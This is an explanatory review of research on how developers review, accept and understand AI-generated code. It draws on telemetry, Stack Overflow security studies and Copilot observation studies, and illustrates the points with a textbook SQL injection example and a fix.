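# How developers review and accept AI-generated code they do not fully understand

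## What does it mean to review, accept and understand a piece of code?

Source code, or just code, is the text of a computer program. Developers write it as instructions in a programming language such as Java or Python, and a computer carries them out. AI systems can now write code too, from a half-finished line or a request in plain English. Most of them are built on large language models (LLMs), which learn from huge quantities of text to predict what comes next. Google said in April 2026 that AI generated roughly three quarters of its new code and that human engineers then reviewed it.

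A person still usually decides whether AI-written code goes into a program. Some researchers count how often developers accept the code or time how long they look at it first, while others test what developers know about it afterwards or search it for flaws. Accepting, reviewing and understanding code are different things, but a figure about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

### How AI-written code reaches a developer

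Developers write code in an editor, which is roughly a word processor for programs. One popular editor is Microsoft's VS Code, which can run Copilot, an AI assistant from the code-hosting company GitHub. The simplest kind of Copilot suggestion is dimmed text that appears at the cursor as the developer types, sometimes completing the line and sometimes adding a whole new block. According to VS Code's documentation, the Tab key accepts the suggestion, Escape dismisses it, and a shortcut accepts only the next word. Microsoft advises developers to run the relevant tests before relying on a suggestion they have accepted into a project, but Tab accepts a suggestion whether or not they test it.

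Developers also get code by describing a problem in a chat window. The reply mixes explanation with blocks of code. The developer accepts a block by clicking a button that inserts it at the cursor or applies it to a file, or by copying and pasting it. Chat is starting to overlap with agents, since the current chat view in VS Code runs agents that can change files themselves.

A coding agent takes on a whole programming task, editing files and running commands, and returns a change that may span many files. Instead of rereading every file in full, the developer looks at a diff, a display of the lines the change adds, removes or alters. VS Code's *Reviewing and controlling agent changes*, a guide for newcomers, describes a display that shows removals in red and additions in green, with Keep and Undo buttons beside each edit and one button at the top that keeps everything. An agent that works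 on a remote computer usually delivers a pull request, a proposed change that someone must approve before it is merged into the project's shared code. Code review is a person's examination of a change before merging, and in practice it mostly means reading the diff.

Two guides describe the Keep button differently. The newcomers' guide tells developers that an agent's edits stay unsaved until they accept them. VS Code's fuller *Review and revert agent changes* says the edits are already on disk, so anyone who runs the program is running the new code, and Keep only clears a "pending" mark. Edits that an agent makes through terminal commands (typed instructions to the operating system) don't appear in the list of pending edits, so a developer can review every listed edit and still miss part of the change. Letting an agent run such a command is a separate decision, called action approval.

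### A login check that lets a stranger in

Suppose a developer asks an assistant for the part of a website that checks logins. The site keeps its users in a database, and programs give most databases their commands in a language called SQL. The suggestion builds the command like this:

```
command = "SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = '" + name
          + "' AND password = '" + scrambled + "'"
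```

The plus signs glue pieces of text together. Some pieces are fixed, and two depend on the visitor: the name they typed and a scrambled version of their password, since a careful site never stores the password itself. When Maria logs in, the database receives:

```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = 'maria' AND password = '8f3a'
```

In other words, find the users whose name is maria and whose stored password is 8f3a. If the database returns a record, the site lets the visitor in. Now a stranger enters `maria' OR '1'='1` as the name, with any password at all:

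```
SELECT * FROM users WHERE username = 'maria' OR '1'='1' AND password = 'c07d'
```

The quotation mark after "maria" ends the name early, so the database treats the rest of the stranger's input as part of the command. SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the condition is true for any user called maria and, because 1 equals 1, for any user whose password matches. Maria's record meets the first half, so the database returns it and the site logs the stranger in as Maria, whatever password the stranger typed.

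This attack is called SQL injection, and the example adapts one in *Prevent SQL injection*, a rule in the Java security standard of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute (SEI). A flaw that an attacker can exploit is called a vulnerability. Researchers usually sort vulnerabilities by type using a public catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks SQL injection second.

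The easiest check is to run the code. For a login page, the developer opens the site, enters their own name and password, and sees whether they get in. This at least rules out code that crashes. Vibe coders, who build software by prompting an AI and judge the result by its behaviour without reading the code, rely on roughly this kind of check.

Testing goes further by running the code on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones. For a login, the right password should work, and a wrong password or an unknown name should fail. The flawed login passes all three tests. A test with a quotation mark in the name could expose the flaw, but someone has to think of that test, and they would probably think of it only if they already had some suspicion of the flaw.

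The developer could also read the code line by line. Each line does what it appears to do, so only a reader who knows that a typed quotation mark can end a name will see the vulnerability. Familiar-looking code can also mislead the reader. SEI gives a second faulty version that uses a "prepared statement", a standard Java defence against this attack, but inserts the visitor's name into the command before the defence can take effect. For the same reason, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on web security, warns about stored procedures, which are commands kept inside the database. Programmers may assume that either one prevents the attack.

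The most demanding check is to explain why nothing a visitor types can alter the command. No such explanation exists for the flawed version, and a person who honestly tries to give one will probably notice. The correct version puts question marks where the name and password belong (`username = ? AND password = ?`) and supplies the two values separately, so whatever the visitor types stays a value. If the visitor types `maria' OR '1'='1` as the name, the database searches for a user with exactly that name and finds none.

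A developer who can explain the code may still want to test it, since a test can catch a mistake that a confident reader has explained away. Reading an explanation is also different from being able to give one. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026), a study of how developers use AI to make sense of code, one participant "almost exclusively read the LLM output instead of the code". Another thought that the AI's long write-up had hidden vital information that the code would have shown.

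### What studies count

Acceptance is the easiest of the three to count because telemetry, the usage data that a tool collects automatically, can record a keystroke or a click. In GitHub's figures for Copilot, pressing the Copy button on a block of code counts as accepting it, but selecting the same block and pressing Ctrl+C does not. The count can therefore include code that a developer copied only to study elsewhere, and miss code that a developer pasted unread into a bank's payment system. GitHub reports the lines that agents add separately from the code that users insert themselves. It advises managers to read a rising acceptance rate as a sign of growing trust and usefulness. That may be right, but trust can grow whether or not developers are checking the code.

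Reviewing is harder to observe. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler et al., 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game with help from GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model. Half used an agent that edited their files. The others used a chatbot that gave only short generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. Afterwards, everyone answered twelve questions about their own code, such as which functions it contained and what would happen if a given line changed. Among the agent users, those who at some point accepted edits just by typing the next request averaged 0.615 out of 1, those who clicked "Accept All" averaged 0.664, and those who accepted changes file by file averaged 0.777.

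Careful review may produce understanding, but these results don't show that it does. The file-by-file group had only seven people, the groups overlapped, and its members had done better on a web programming quiz before they started. Even they fell short of the average among the students with the chatbot. The researchers also recorded only clicks, and someone can click "Accept" on six files without reading any of them.

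Researchers can't observe understanding directly. Wyrich (2023), in *Source Code Comprehension*, a review of fifty years of theory, calls it a construct that researchers infer from how people perform on tasks. These tasks vary widely, and the few studies that have compared common measures mostly found that the measures don't correlate with one another. So one experiment can report that AI assistance harmed understanding while another reports no effect, and both can be right about what they measured.

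Wyrich's definition makes understanding a matter of degree, which researchers should judge against the task at hand. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, applied it in a study of 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant wrote one small Java program by hand and another with a chat assistant running Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025. For a third program, they read only the description. The researchers then planted errors, such as a reversed condition or an off-by-one count, and asked the participants without warning to find them. Participants found 88.5% of the errors in their handwritten code, 80% in the code they had produced with AI and 66.9% in code they had never seen. Memory accounts for part of the difference. Participants attributed 59.3% of the errors they found in handwritten code to remembering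 the original, compared with 34.3% in AI-assisted code.

The gap between handwritten and AI-assisted code is modest, and the statistical evidence for it is not strong (p = 0.043 on the researchers' combined measure of speed and accuracy). Each program was also a single method, and each participant's code had to pass the researchers' tests before the search for errors began. Three participants saw little or no difference in their own understanding at this size but expected one in larger programs.

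Wyrich's review describes a distinction that researchers made in the 1980s between weak and strong mental models. A programmer with a weak model knows what each part of a program does, while one with a strong model also knows how the parts affect each other while the program runs. In the login example, a developer with a weak model can say that the code checks a name and a password, and could probably change the wording of its error message. To vouch for the code's security, the developer needs a strong model, because the flaw lies in how the code passes the typed name into the database command.

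In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (2026), the software engineering professor Diomidis Spinellis doubts that developers know how well they understand a piece of code. A programmer working alone on unfamiliar code has to understand it or the change won't work, but he argues that nothing forces a developer to understand an AI-written change that already passes its tests. He adds that people tend to overrate their understanding of how mechanisms work, citing experiments in which students thought they could explain a sewing machine or a can opener far better than they could.

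The evidence from code is slightly more encouraging. In Oertel and colleagues' study, 18 of the 33 participants who rated their own understanding gave their handwritten and AI-assisted code the same score, which looks like Spinellis's illusion. But participants who gave themselves higher ratings found the planted errors faster. In Balepur and colleagues' experiment, agent users rated their understanding lower than chatbot users did, yet still preferred the agent. Some of these developers seem to have known they were giving up some understanding. Ten of Oertel and colleagues' participants said they had checked the AI's code only superficially, and one described this as "tests pass, zap, done. That's a problem for my future self."

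*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study of developers who build AI agents for software work, uses the term comprehension debt for accepting code before anyone on the team can explain, modify and maintain it safely. Understanding the code later may be harder than it would be with a colleague's code. Practitioners in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which draws on developers' public discussions, complain that no human formed the intention behind AI-written code, so reviewers have to reconstruct it with nobody to ask.

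### Automation bias

Automation bias, a term psychologists used long before AI wrote code, is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation with too little independent checking. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments and describes two kinds of error. A person makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong recommendation, and an error of omission by overlooking a problem the system failed to raise. With the login code, accepting the glued-together command because the assistant offered it would be an error of commission. If the assistant also never limited how many passwords a visitor may try, failing to notice would be an error of omission. A diff gives little help with that second error because it doesn't show code that nobody wrote.

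Parasuraman and Manzey found automation bias in novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. They concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it, and they trace it largely to attention. The related problem of automation complacency appears when other tasks compete with monitoring the machine. This seems to describe a developer running three agents at once better than a reviewer with one short diff and plenty of time. Their review predates AI coding assistants by more than a decade, so we would need studies of programmers to know how far its conclusions apply to code.

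The word "bias" also implies a mistake, which unchecked code isn't always. Eleven participants in Oertel and colleagues' interviews were more comfortable giving the AI work that was less critical, less complex or easy to verify, and were more willing to tolerate a weaker understanding of the result. A developer who skims a throwaway script for one of these reasons is judging how much checking it deserves, but a click on "Accept All" looks the same in telemetry whether it reflects that judgment or a mistake.

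## How well did developers understand borrowed code before AI?

Developers were using other people's code in their programs long before AI assistants could write it for them. Through the 2010s, much of that code came from Stack Overflow, a website launched in 2008 where programmers answer each other's questions, often with snippets (short pieces of code) that anyone can copy. Readers can vote posts up or down and comment on them, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. On its company blog, Stack Overflow (2019) defended copying as an efficient way to reuse good solutions, but said problems start when developers use example code without trying to understand its implications.

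If developers regularly did that in 2015, then AI didn't create the habit, though it may have changed the scale.

### Tracing snippets into Android apps

Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017), in *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, searched 1,305,820 free Android apps for code from Stack Overflow. They started from every Android question and answer posted by March 2016 and kept about 4,000 snippets that use security libraries, which provide ready-made code for tasks like encryption and secure connections. Two reviewers read the 1,360 distinct snippets that came from answers, with a third to settle disagreements, and labelled 420 insecure. They counted a snippet as insecure only if it had an obvious flaw, such as an outdated encryption method or a secret key written into the code, where anyone who takes the app apart can find it. Code that fell short of best practice but wasn't easy to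 attack counted as secure.

The team then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to sort the rest. In its best test run, it caught 65 of 84 insecure snippets and wrongly flagged 7 of 188 secure ones. It labelled 1,161 (30%) of all 3,834 distinct snippets insecure. The true number is probably higher, because the labels were lenient and the classifier missed some insecure snippets.

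The researchers couldn't search apps for the snippets' text because Google's store distributes compiled apps, which contain instructions for the phone instead of the code the developer wrote. They converted the snippets and apps into a common form and mapped how data passes from one instruction to the next. They counted a match when the two maps were at least 91% alike and the app also contained the snippet's security commands and fixed values, such as the name of the encryption method. This would still detect a snippet if the developer had renamed a variable, but not if they had replaced the example key with their own. The researchers couldn't look for about a quarter of the snippets, which were too broken to convert.

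Insecure snippets appeared in 196,403 apps, or 15% of the total. Only 73,839 apps contained a security-related snippet that was secure. The apps with insecure snippets included 4,243 finance apps and 2,000 medical apps.

One snippet accounts for most of this. It turned up in 180,388 apps, and its core is a line like this:

```
public void checkServerTrusted(...) { }
```

When an app contacts a bank's server, the server presents a certificate, a digital document that proves the server is the bank's. The braces should hold instructions for rejecting a false certificate. With nothing between them, the app accepts any certificate, including a forged one from a stranger who controls the café's wifi and can then read or change whatever the app sends. This code appeals to developers because it makes certificate errors go away. Like the flawed login in the previous section, it works perfectly in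 ordinary use.

The figure of 180,388 is good evidence that a great many apps lacked the check, but weaker evidence of copying. Empty methods have no data flow to compare, so the researchers matched this snippet by its method names, which Java dictates. A developer who made the same mistake independently would have written the same code. The researchers matched the other insecure snippets by the stricter procedure and found them in 43,941 apps, or about 3%.

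The direction of copying is uncertain too. Nearly all the matching apps matched code from a question, and only 40,786 matched code from an answer. People usually post code in a question because they already have it and it isn't working, so some of these developers may have posted their own code or copied it from the same source as the person asking. Fischer and colleagues accept that the code in both places could have come from a third source, but they think this is unlikely, partly because snippets with more views on Stack Overflow also appeared in more apps.

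Even proof that a developer copied a snippet wouldn't show how well they understood it. In earlier interviews that the team cites, some developers had switched off certificate checks for testing and forgotten to switch them back on, while others hadn't understood what they were switching off. Both mistakes leave the same empty braces in the finished app's code. Written warnings don't show what developers understood either. Insecure snippets that other users had warned about turned up in more apps than those without warnings, and the most common snippet had several. Popular code gets both more copies and more comments, so the warnings probably didn't encourage copying. But they clearly failed to stop many people, who may have skipped the comments, misunderstood them, or decided the risk didn't matter.

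### Working code and secure code

Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe an experiment, which they first reported in *You Get Where You're Looking for* (2016), that gives a closer view of what developers were thinking. They asked 54 Android developers, most of them students, to add features to a location-tracking app in four tasks of 20 to 30 minutes each. The tasks included storing a user's login details and making a secure connection to a server whose certificate carried the wrong name. One group could use only Stack Overflow, another only Android's official documentation, and a third only two programming books, while the fourth could use anything. The researchers had checked that every source contained a secure solution to every task. They didn't mention security in the instructions, and they judged the security only of solutions that worked.

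| Permitted source | Working solutions | Secure, among those that worked |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow | 35 | 18 (51%) |
| Free choice | 29 | 19 (66%) |
| Books | 37 | 27 (73%) |
| Official documentation | 21 | 18 (86%) |

The percentages look bad for Stack Overflow, and its gaps with the books and the documentation are statistically significant, though its gap with free choice is not (p = 0.07). But with 13 or 14 people in each group, the Stack Overflow and documentation groups produced the same number of solutions that both worked and were secure. The Stack Overflow group also produced 17 that worked but were insecure, against three from the documentation group, whose members more often failed to finish. I think that difference matters more than the percentages suggest, because developers know when a task is unfinished but can mistake an insecure solution for a finished one.

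Some of the people who pasted insecure code knew it was insecure. One said "I know this is a very bad idea" and used the snippet anyway. Another did the same after remarking that nobody should do this in a real app. A third, however, complained while scrolling through snippets, "I do not understand this, and nobody explains it." Participants who had only the books or the documentation could often explain what a secure solution needed, sometimes in rough pseudocode, but still couldn't write one that ran. So participants who understood a solution did not always have working code, and vice versa. Acar and colleagues also found that the 14 professionals finished slightly more tasks than the other participants, but their solutions were about as secure.

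The time limit probably pushed people towards pasting. Members of the free-choice group visited the official documentation more than Stack Overflow, but often used a Stack Overflow snippet as time ran out. Anyone who said they would never do this in a real app may have been telling the truth. Still, when the team analysed a random sample of 200,000 apps from Google's store, it found many of the participants' mistakes there too. In the team's survey of 295 app developers, most of those who had looked up certificates or encryption said they did so much as they would for any other programming problem.

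### Could readers tell a good answer from a bad one?

A developer who doesn't understand a snippet might still choose well by relying on people who do. Stack Overflow's votes and accepted-answer marks seem designed to help developers do this.

Fischer, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, examined how reliable security advice on Stack Overflow was. They collected snippets of Java security code that appeared on the site more than once, labelled them by hand, and found 785 secure answers and 644 insecure ones. Among the answers about secure connections, 70% were insecure.

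Insecure answers had a higher average score than secure ones, 14 against 5, and about twice the views. The difference in scores was not statistically significant (p = 0.97), which suggests that a few very popular posts pulled up the average. Readers could therefore learn almost nothing about an answer's security from its votes. Of 536 accepted answers, 239 (45%) were insecure, the same share as among all the answers in the study. About a third of the answers from the site's most trusted users were insecure, which is a little better than average, but not enough to make a user's reputation a reliable guide.

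Repetition could mislead readers as well. The largest group of near-identical insecure code had 32 snippets, all dealing with secure connections. One answer included a warning and six had a warning in the comments, but the other 25 had none. Reading more of the site wouldn't necessarily have helped, and neither would using a search engine. Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags (2021) found that insecure Stack Overflow code appeared in Google's top results and that people clicked on it more often than on secure code.

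Most of this research concerns Java and encryption, where mistakes are easy to make. *An Empirical Study of C++ Vulnerabilities in Crowd-Sourced Code Examples* (Verdi, Sami and colleagues, 2019) instead studied C++ and traced copies by finding answers whose web address appears in the source code of a GitHub project, so somebody had at least credited the post. The 72,483 snippets contained many repeats, so the reviewers read one from each of 2,056 groups. They found 99 vulnerable snippets of 31 types, about one in twenty of the distinct snippets. These had spread to 2,859 projects.

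A link to a Stack Overflow post is better evidence of copying than similar code is, but the developer may have cited the post without copying from it, and the link doesn't show which version of an answer they used. Counting links also leaves out uncredited copying. In a survey that Verdi and colleagues cite, 49% of 122 Stack Overflow users had copied code without crediting the post.

The most useful result here may be how hard the reviewing was. Three people trained in C++ security did the first round, and their agreement scored 0.26, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A professor and twelve graduate students then had to settle the cases by discussion and vote. The review took 868 hours, or roughly 25 minutes per distinct snippet. Very few developers with a deadline would spend that long on a few borrowed lines, and these reviewers already knew they were looking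 for vulnerabilities.

These counts can also go out of date, because users keep editing old answers. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) repeated six earlier security studies on newer data from the site, and four gave significantly different results. One C++ snippet had three flaws in December 2018 but only one by July 2020, after an edit. The edit did not fix copies that developers had already pasted into their own code. Despite such edits, a larger share of C and C++ snippets was vulnerable in the newer data.

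The Android study was one of the two that held up. Both concern misuse of Java's encryption tools, and Jallow and Bugiel suggest that few readers have the expertise to spot and fix those mistakes. If so, readers were least likely to correct the mistakes that people copying the code most needed them to catch.

### Reviewing a colleague's code

Developers also spent a lot of time reading their colleagues' changes, which we might expect them to understand better than code from strangers. Bacchelli and Bird (2013) studied such reviews at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*. They watched and interviewed 17 people reviewing changes, sorted 570 review comments by hand, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

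In Bacchelli and Bird's study, 44% of managers and 44% of programmers gave finding defects as their top reason for review. But only 78 of the 570 review comments (14%) were about defects, and most of those concerned small errors of logic, such as a wrong condition. Five were about security. Comments on style, readability and unused code were about twice as common as comments on defects. Bacchelli and Bird think it more likely that reviewers didn't understand the changes well enough to find defects than that there were few to find, and the interviews support this. Several interviewees named understanding as their main difficulty, and one tester said it took most of the reviewing time. A developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting "while missing the fact that there were security issues". In the survey, programmers rated finding defects as the goal that requires the most understanding.

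Of the 873 programmers, 91% said unfamiliar files took longer to review, and 82% said reviewers who knew the files gave different feedback, mostly deeper and more detailed. When reviewers didn't understand the code, they read the description, tried running it or emailed the author. Between 20% and 40% of the time, they talked to the author in person.

Ordinary code review before AI didn't guarantee that a second person understood the code. But somebody nearby could usually explain why the change existed, unless that person had pasted it from Stack Overflow. With AI-written code there may be no such person, and practitioners complained about this in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*.

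### From copied code to generated code

In *Just another copy and paste?*, Hamer, d'Amorim and Williams (2024) compared code from Stack Overflow and ChatGPT. They took security-related Java questions from the collection behind the 2019 study of answer quality and gave them to ChatGPT, which was running GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones. They kept only code that compiled, which ruled out most Stack Overflow snippets because those are usually fragments. They then checked the remaining 108 snippets from each source with CodeQL, GitHub's tool for finding known patterns of flaws.

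CodeQL reported 248 flaws in ChatGPT's code and 302 in Stack Overflow's. Hamer and colleagues present this as a significant advantage for ChatGPT (p = 0.02), and it may be one, but I wouldn't put much weight on it. Flaws cluster, and one Stack Overflow snippet alone had 24. When the researchers compared the snippets pair by pair, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.25). By another count ChatGPT did slightly worse, with at least one flaw in 87 of its snippets against 83 of Stack Overflow's. Some of the "vulnerabilities" are also matters of general quality, such as code that never runs. (One sentence in the paper's conclusion gives ChatGPT the larger number of flaws, which contradicts the results and is presumably a slip.)

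The code from ChatGPT and Stack Overflow differed more in the kinds of flaws than in the number. Only 25% of the distinct flaws appeared in both. One mistake with random numbers appeared 16 times in the Stack Overflow code and never in ChatGPT's, while ChatGPT wrote passwords or keys into the code 36 times, compared with 20 times on Stack Overflow. A developer who had learned which mistakes to expect on Stack Overflow would have had to learn a partly different set for ChatGPT.

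In *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2024) gave 100 Stack Overflow questions about encryption to GPT-3.5, each from a post with at least one security mistake. When they pasted in the question unchanged, the model repeated almost every mistake in its answer. When they asked for a secure solution, it fixed the mistakes in 42 cases. When they pointed to the exact line at fault, it fixed 26 more. The flaw remained in the other 32 cases, and was usually an encryption mode that the model did not identify as a problem.

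These numbers come from an old model, but the order of the steps would matter with any model that makes such mistakes. A developer who suspects nothing asks for working code and gets the first result. To ask for a secure version, a developer needs some awareness that security is at stake, and in Acar and colleagues' experiment, participants thinking aloud didn't mention security in 79% of tasks. To point to the faulty line, a developer needs most of the knowledge required to fix it.

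A Stack Overflow answer has an author with a history on the site, a score, comments, and often thousands of other readers, whereas usually only one person sees a generated answer before it goes into the program. The evidence above suggests that losing the votes and the accepted mark matters little, at least for security, because they didn't help readers choose. Losing the comments matters more. Some comments pointed out vulnerabilities, some led to edits, and Verdi and colleagues told their reviewers to read them for clues. An assistant may make the same mistake in a thousand private conversations, where no one can leave a warning for the next person.

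A Stack Overflow snippet answers somebody else's question, so the developer has to find it, decide whether it applies and usually adapt it. In Acar and colleagues' experiment, the Stack Overflow group averaged 23 searches and 53 pages over the four tasks. They must have read some of what they found, but nearly half of their working solutions were insecure, so I wouldn't call it careful study. An assistant can write code for the developer's own project, using the project's names, and the developer can accept it with less searching and adapting. The assistant's code also looks more like code the developer might have written, which I'd guess makes developers less suspicious of it.

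With generated code, the participant who complained that nobody explained the snippet could now ask an assistant, get an explanation in seconds, and keep asking. A developer who does this may understand more than someone who copied from a forum in 2015. Whether many developers do is harder to study than copying was. Fischer and colleagues could search 1.3 million apps for a known snippet because the copies were nearly identical. Generated code varies from one project to the next and has no public page to match it against, so researchers have had to rely more on records of what developers accept and how long they spend on it.

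## What do acceptance rates and checking times show?

The records that researchers have used most come from the simplest kind of suggestion, the dimmed text that developers accept with the Tab key. The editor logs each suggestion it shows, whether the developer accepts it, and when each event happens. Most of this evidence concerns tools from 2022 to 2024, and the closest observations of developers at work date from 2022. Newer models have since replaced those in the tools studied, but developers still use this kind of suggestion heavily. In *The road to better completions*, published in October 2025, GitHub called code completion Copilot's most widely used feature.

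### How often developers press Tab

The acceptance rate, the number of accepted suggestions divided by the number shown, became the standard figure because it matched how productive developers felt. GitHub's *Research* (2022), a blog post by a member of the Copilot team, compared what users said about their productivity with their usage data. Several measures matched users' answers, including the number of characters Copilot had contributed, but the acceptance rate matched them most closely.

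A year later, GitHub's *The economic impact of the AI-powered developer lifecycle* (2023) reported an average acceptance rate of nearly 30% among 934,533 Copilot users, and the rate rose as people grew used to the tool. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023), which used the same measure, described a 30% rate as "representing real productivity gains". That claim goes further than the 2022 evidence, which was about how productive people felt.

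Later figures from companies are mostly similar. *Experience with GitHub Copilot for Developer Productivity at Zoominfo* (Bakal, Dasdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 26 days of Copilot use in late 2024 at ZoomInfo, a business-data company with about 400 developers. The developers accepted 33% of suggestions but only 20% of suggested lines, so they must have favoured short suggestions or taken only parts of longer ones. The acceptance rate for suggestions counts accepting one word of a suggestion the same as accepting all of it, and accepting a single line the same as accepting a hundred.

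The acceptance rate at ZoomInfo also tended to rise at weekends, and Bakal and colleagues don't know why. Perhaps different people were working, or the same people were doing easier work or checking less carefully, but the log would look the same in each case.

de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues (2026), in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion*, report 31% for JetBrains, which makes several popular code editors. They also warn against reading the figure as a gain in productivity. They cite an experiment in which experienced developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

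Acceptance rates in some places are well below a third. *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming* (Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova, 2025) reports that developers at a Russian research centre accepted 18.4% of suggestions before the researchers changed how the tool worked. Data from one large technology company imply a rate of about 10%.

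### Raising the rate by hiding suggestions

These differences needn't reflect differences between developers, because a company can raise its acceptance rate by showing fewer suggestions. JetBrains does this with a small model that examines each suggestion before the developer sees it and hides those that the developer will probably reject. De Moor and colleagues tested this filter by giving it to some users and not others. The acceptance rate rose by 47% for Java, 33% for Python and 48% for Kotlin. (These are relative increases, so a rise of 47% would take a rate of 20% to about 29%.)

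Meanwhile, the share of all code that came from completions fell by 10% to 14%. These falls were not statistically significant, with only 62 to 151 users in each group, so the true change may be smaller. But there is no sign that the higher acceptance rate meant more accepted code. If a developer accepts 34 of 100 suggestions and a filter hides 30 that they would have rejected, the rate rises from 34% to 49% while the same 34 suggestions go into the program.

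Al Awad and colleagues' tool decided whether to request a suggestion based on the developer's typing speed, pauses and other recent activity, but not the code. After they switched it on, the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2% with the same language model. The tool blocked 768 of 2,190 requests. If developers had still accepted suggestions for 18.4% of all requests, including blocked ones, the rate among those shown would have been about 28%. So showing fewer suggestions can explain most of the rise but not all of it. Better timing may have made developers more receptive, but the researchers compared two periods instead of assigning people at random, and only nine developers used the tool regularly, so the rest of the rise may instead reflect a change in their work.

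GitHub built the original Copilot to maximise the acceptance rate, but said in October 2025 that this could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the accepted characters that developers keep. Its new model scored 20% higher than the old one on that measure and 12% higher on acceptance rate.

Microsoft's teams for AI and VS Code describe a similar approach in *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026). They check which accepted characters remain after 30 seconds and after five minutes, and they track dismissed and ignored suggestions. These numbers depend partly on the editor, because in one test dismissals fell by 22.4% with no change to the model when the team stopped the editor from showing developers suggestions they had already ignored. Researchers have not settled on a standard measure of productivity with these tools, according to *Developers'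 Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026).

Counting the characters that survive is an improvement, since it leaves out code that a developer accepts and immediately deletes. But it still doesn't distinguish code that someone checked from code that nobody looked at again. The flawed login from the first section, for example, would pass the five-minute test.

### What developers do before and after accepting

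Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied what happens between logged events. They recruited 21 programmers through email lists at their own large organisation and gave each a small task with a 20-minute limit, such as adding a function to an existing program. All but two participants worked in Python. Participants used the August 2022 version of Copilot, and 11 had never used Copilot before.

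Immediately afterwards, each programmer watched a recording of their own screen, which the researchers had split into segments wherever Copilot showed a suggestion or the programmer responded to one. The programmer gave each segment one of twelve labels for what they had been doing, such as writing new code, waiting for a suggestion or verifying one. The 21 programmers labelled 3,137 segments.

Copilot showed the participants 1,024 suggestions, and they accepted 34%. Individual acceptance rates ranged from 14% to 61%. On average, participants spent 22.4% of the session verifying suggestions, more than they spent on any other activity. Writing new functionality came second at about 14%. Five of the twelve activities involve Copilot directly: verifying its suggestions, waiting for them, editing them, writing prompts, and accepting a suggestion with the intention of thinking about it later.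 Together they took up 51.5% of the session.

The study had no group working without Copilot, so it can't tell us whether verifying suggestions slowed the programmers down overall. Some of that time may have replaced time they would otherwise have spent writing the same code or searching the web, and 17 of the 21 thought they had finished faster with the tool. A session lasted about 12 minutes and included about 49 suggestions, so the 22.4% of time spent verifying works out to a little over three seconds per suggestion.

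The most revealing of the twelve labels is deferred verification, which means accepting code first and intending to check it later. The programmers used it 61 times. Some wanted to see the code in the editor's usual colours, which are easier to read than dimmed text. Others wanted to see what Copilot would suggest next. In one example, Copilot was writing a program a line at a time, and one line used a function, `cost`, that didn't exist yet. Copilot suggested that function next, but it relied on another missing function. Nobody could have verified the first line properly until both functions existed, so accepting it and reading on was reasonable.

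Programmers in this state accepted 98% of suggestions, but that rate means little because the label describes someone who accepts a suggestion without fully verifying it. Programmers who were verifying a suggestion while it was on screen accepted 70% or 80% of the time (the paper gives both figures).

Programmers went on to edit 53% of the suggestions they had accepted before checking, but only 18% of those they had verified first. Length doesn't explain the gap, since the two groups of suggestions were about equally long. Checking early may have weeded out the suggestions that needed work, or programmers may have put off checking the ones they already knew were incomplete and planned to edit. Either way, the log counted every deferred suggestion as a success, even though programmers later changed more than half of them.

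Deferral also distorts measurements of checking time. Deferred suggestions were accepted an average of 3.25 seconds after they appeared, but the average rose to 15.21 seconds when Mozannar and colleagues added the checking that came afterwards. A few long checks pull that average up, but the median also rose, from about 2 seconds to 6.5. For suggestions that programmers had verified before accepting, the average rose from 3.96 to 7.03 seconds because they sometimes went back for another look. A log that stops timing when the programmer presses Tab therefore misses nearly half of the checking time for these suggestions and almost four-fifths for deferred ones.

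Programmers verified a deferred suggestion immediately afterwards 53.2% of the time, and otherwise turned to something else. Some probably came back to it later, and some may never have done so. The sessions were short and nobody had to keep using the code, so it is hard to guess what the same people would do in a project they had to maintain.

The labels are also limited because each segment could have only one, even if the programmer had done several things, and because programmers reported their own thoughts from memory, although only minutes later. Mozannar and colleagues recommended counting the suggestions that remain in the code after a period such as ten minutes, which is close to what GitHub and Microsoft now do.

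### Checking a line you expected and a line you didn't

Whether a few seconds is enough to check a suggestion can depend on what the developer already knows. In *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova (2022) watched 20 programmers, 15 from universities and five from industry, think aloud while using Copilot for 20 to 40 minutes each. The researchers started without a hypothesis, tagged what they saw in the recordings, and designed new tasks as patterns emerged. They concluded that programmers switch between two modes, which they called acceleration and exploration.

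In acceleration, the programmer has already broken the problem into small steps, knows roughly what the next line should be, and uses Copilot to save typing. They compare the suggestion with the line they had in mind, looking for an expected function name or a familiar structure such as a loop, and accept or reject it almost at once. One participant typed the first letters of a command to send a message, saw Copilot complete it, and accepted immediately. Another got 16 lines when they wanted far fewer, and after four seconds said "Oh God, no. Absolutely not".

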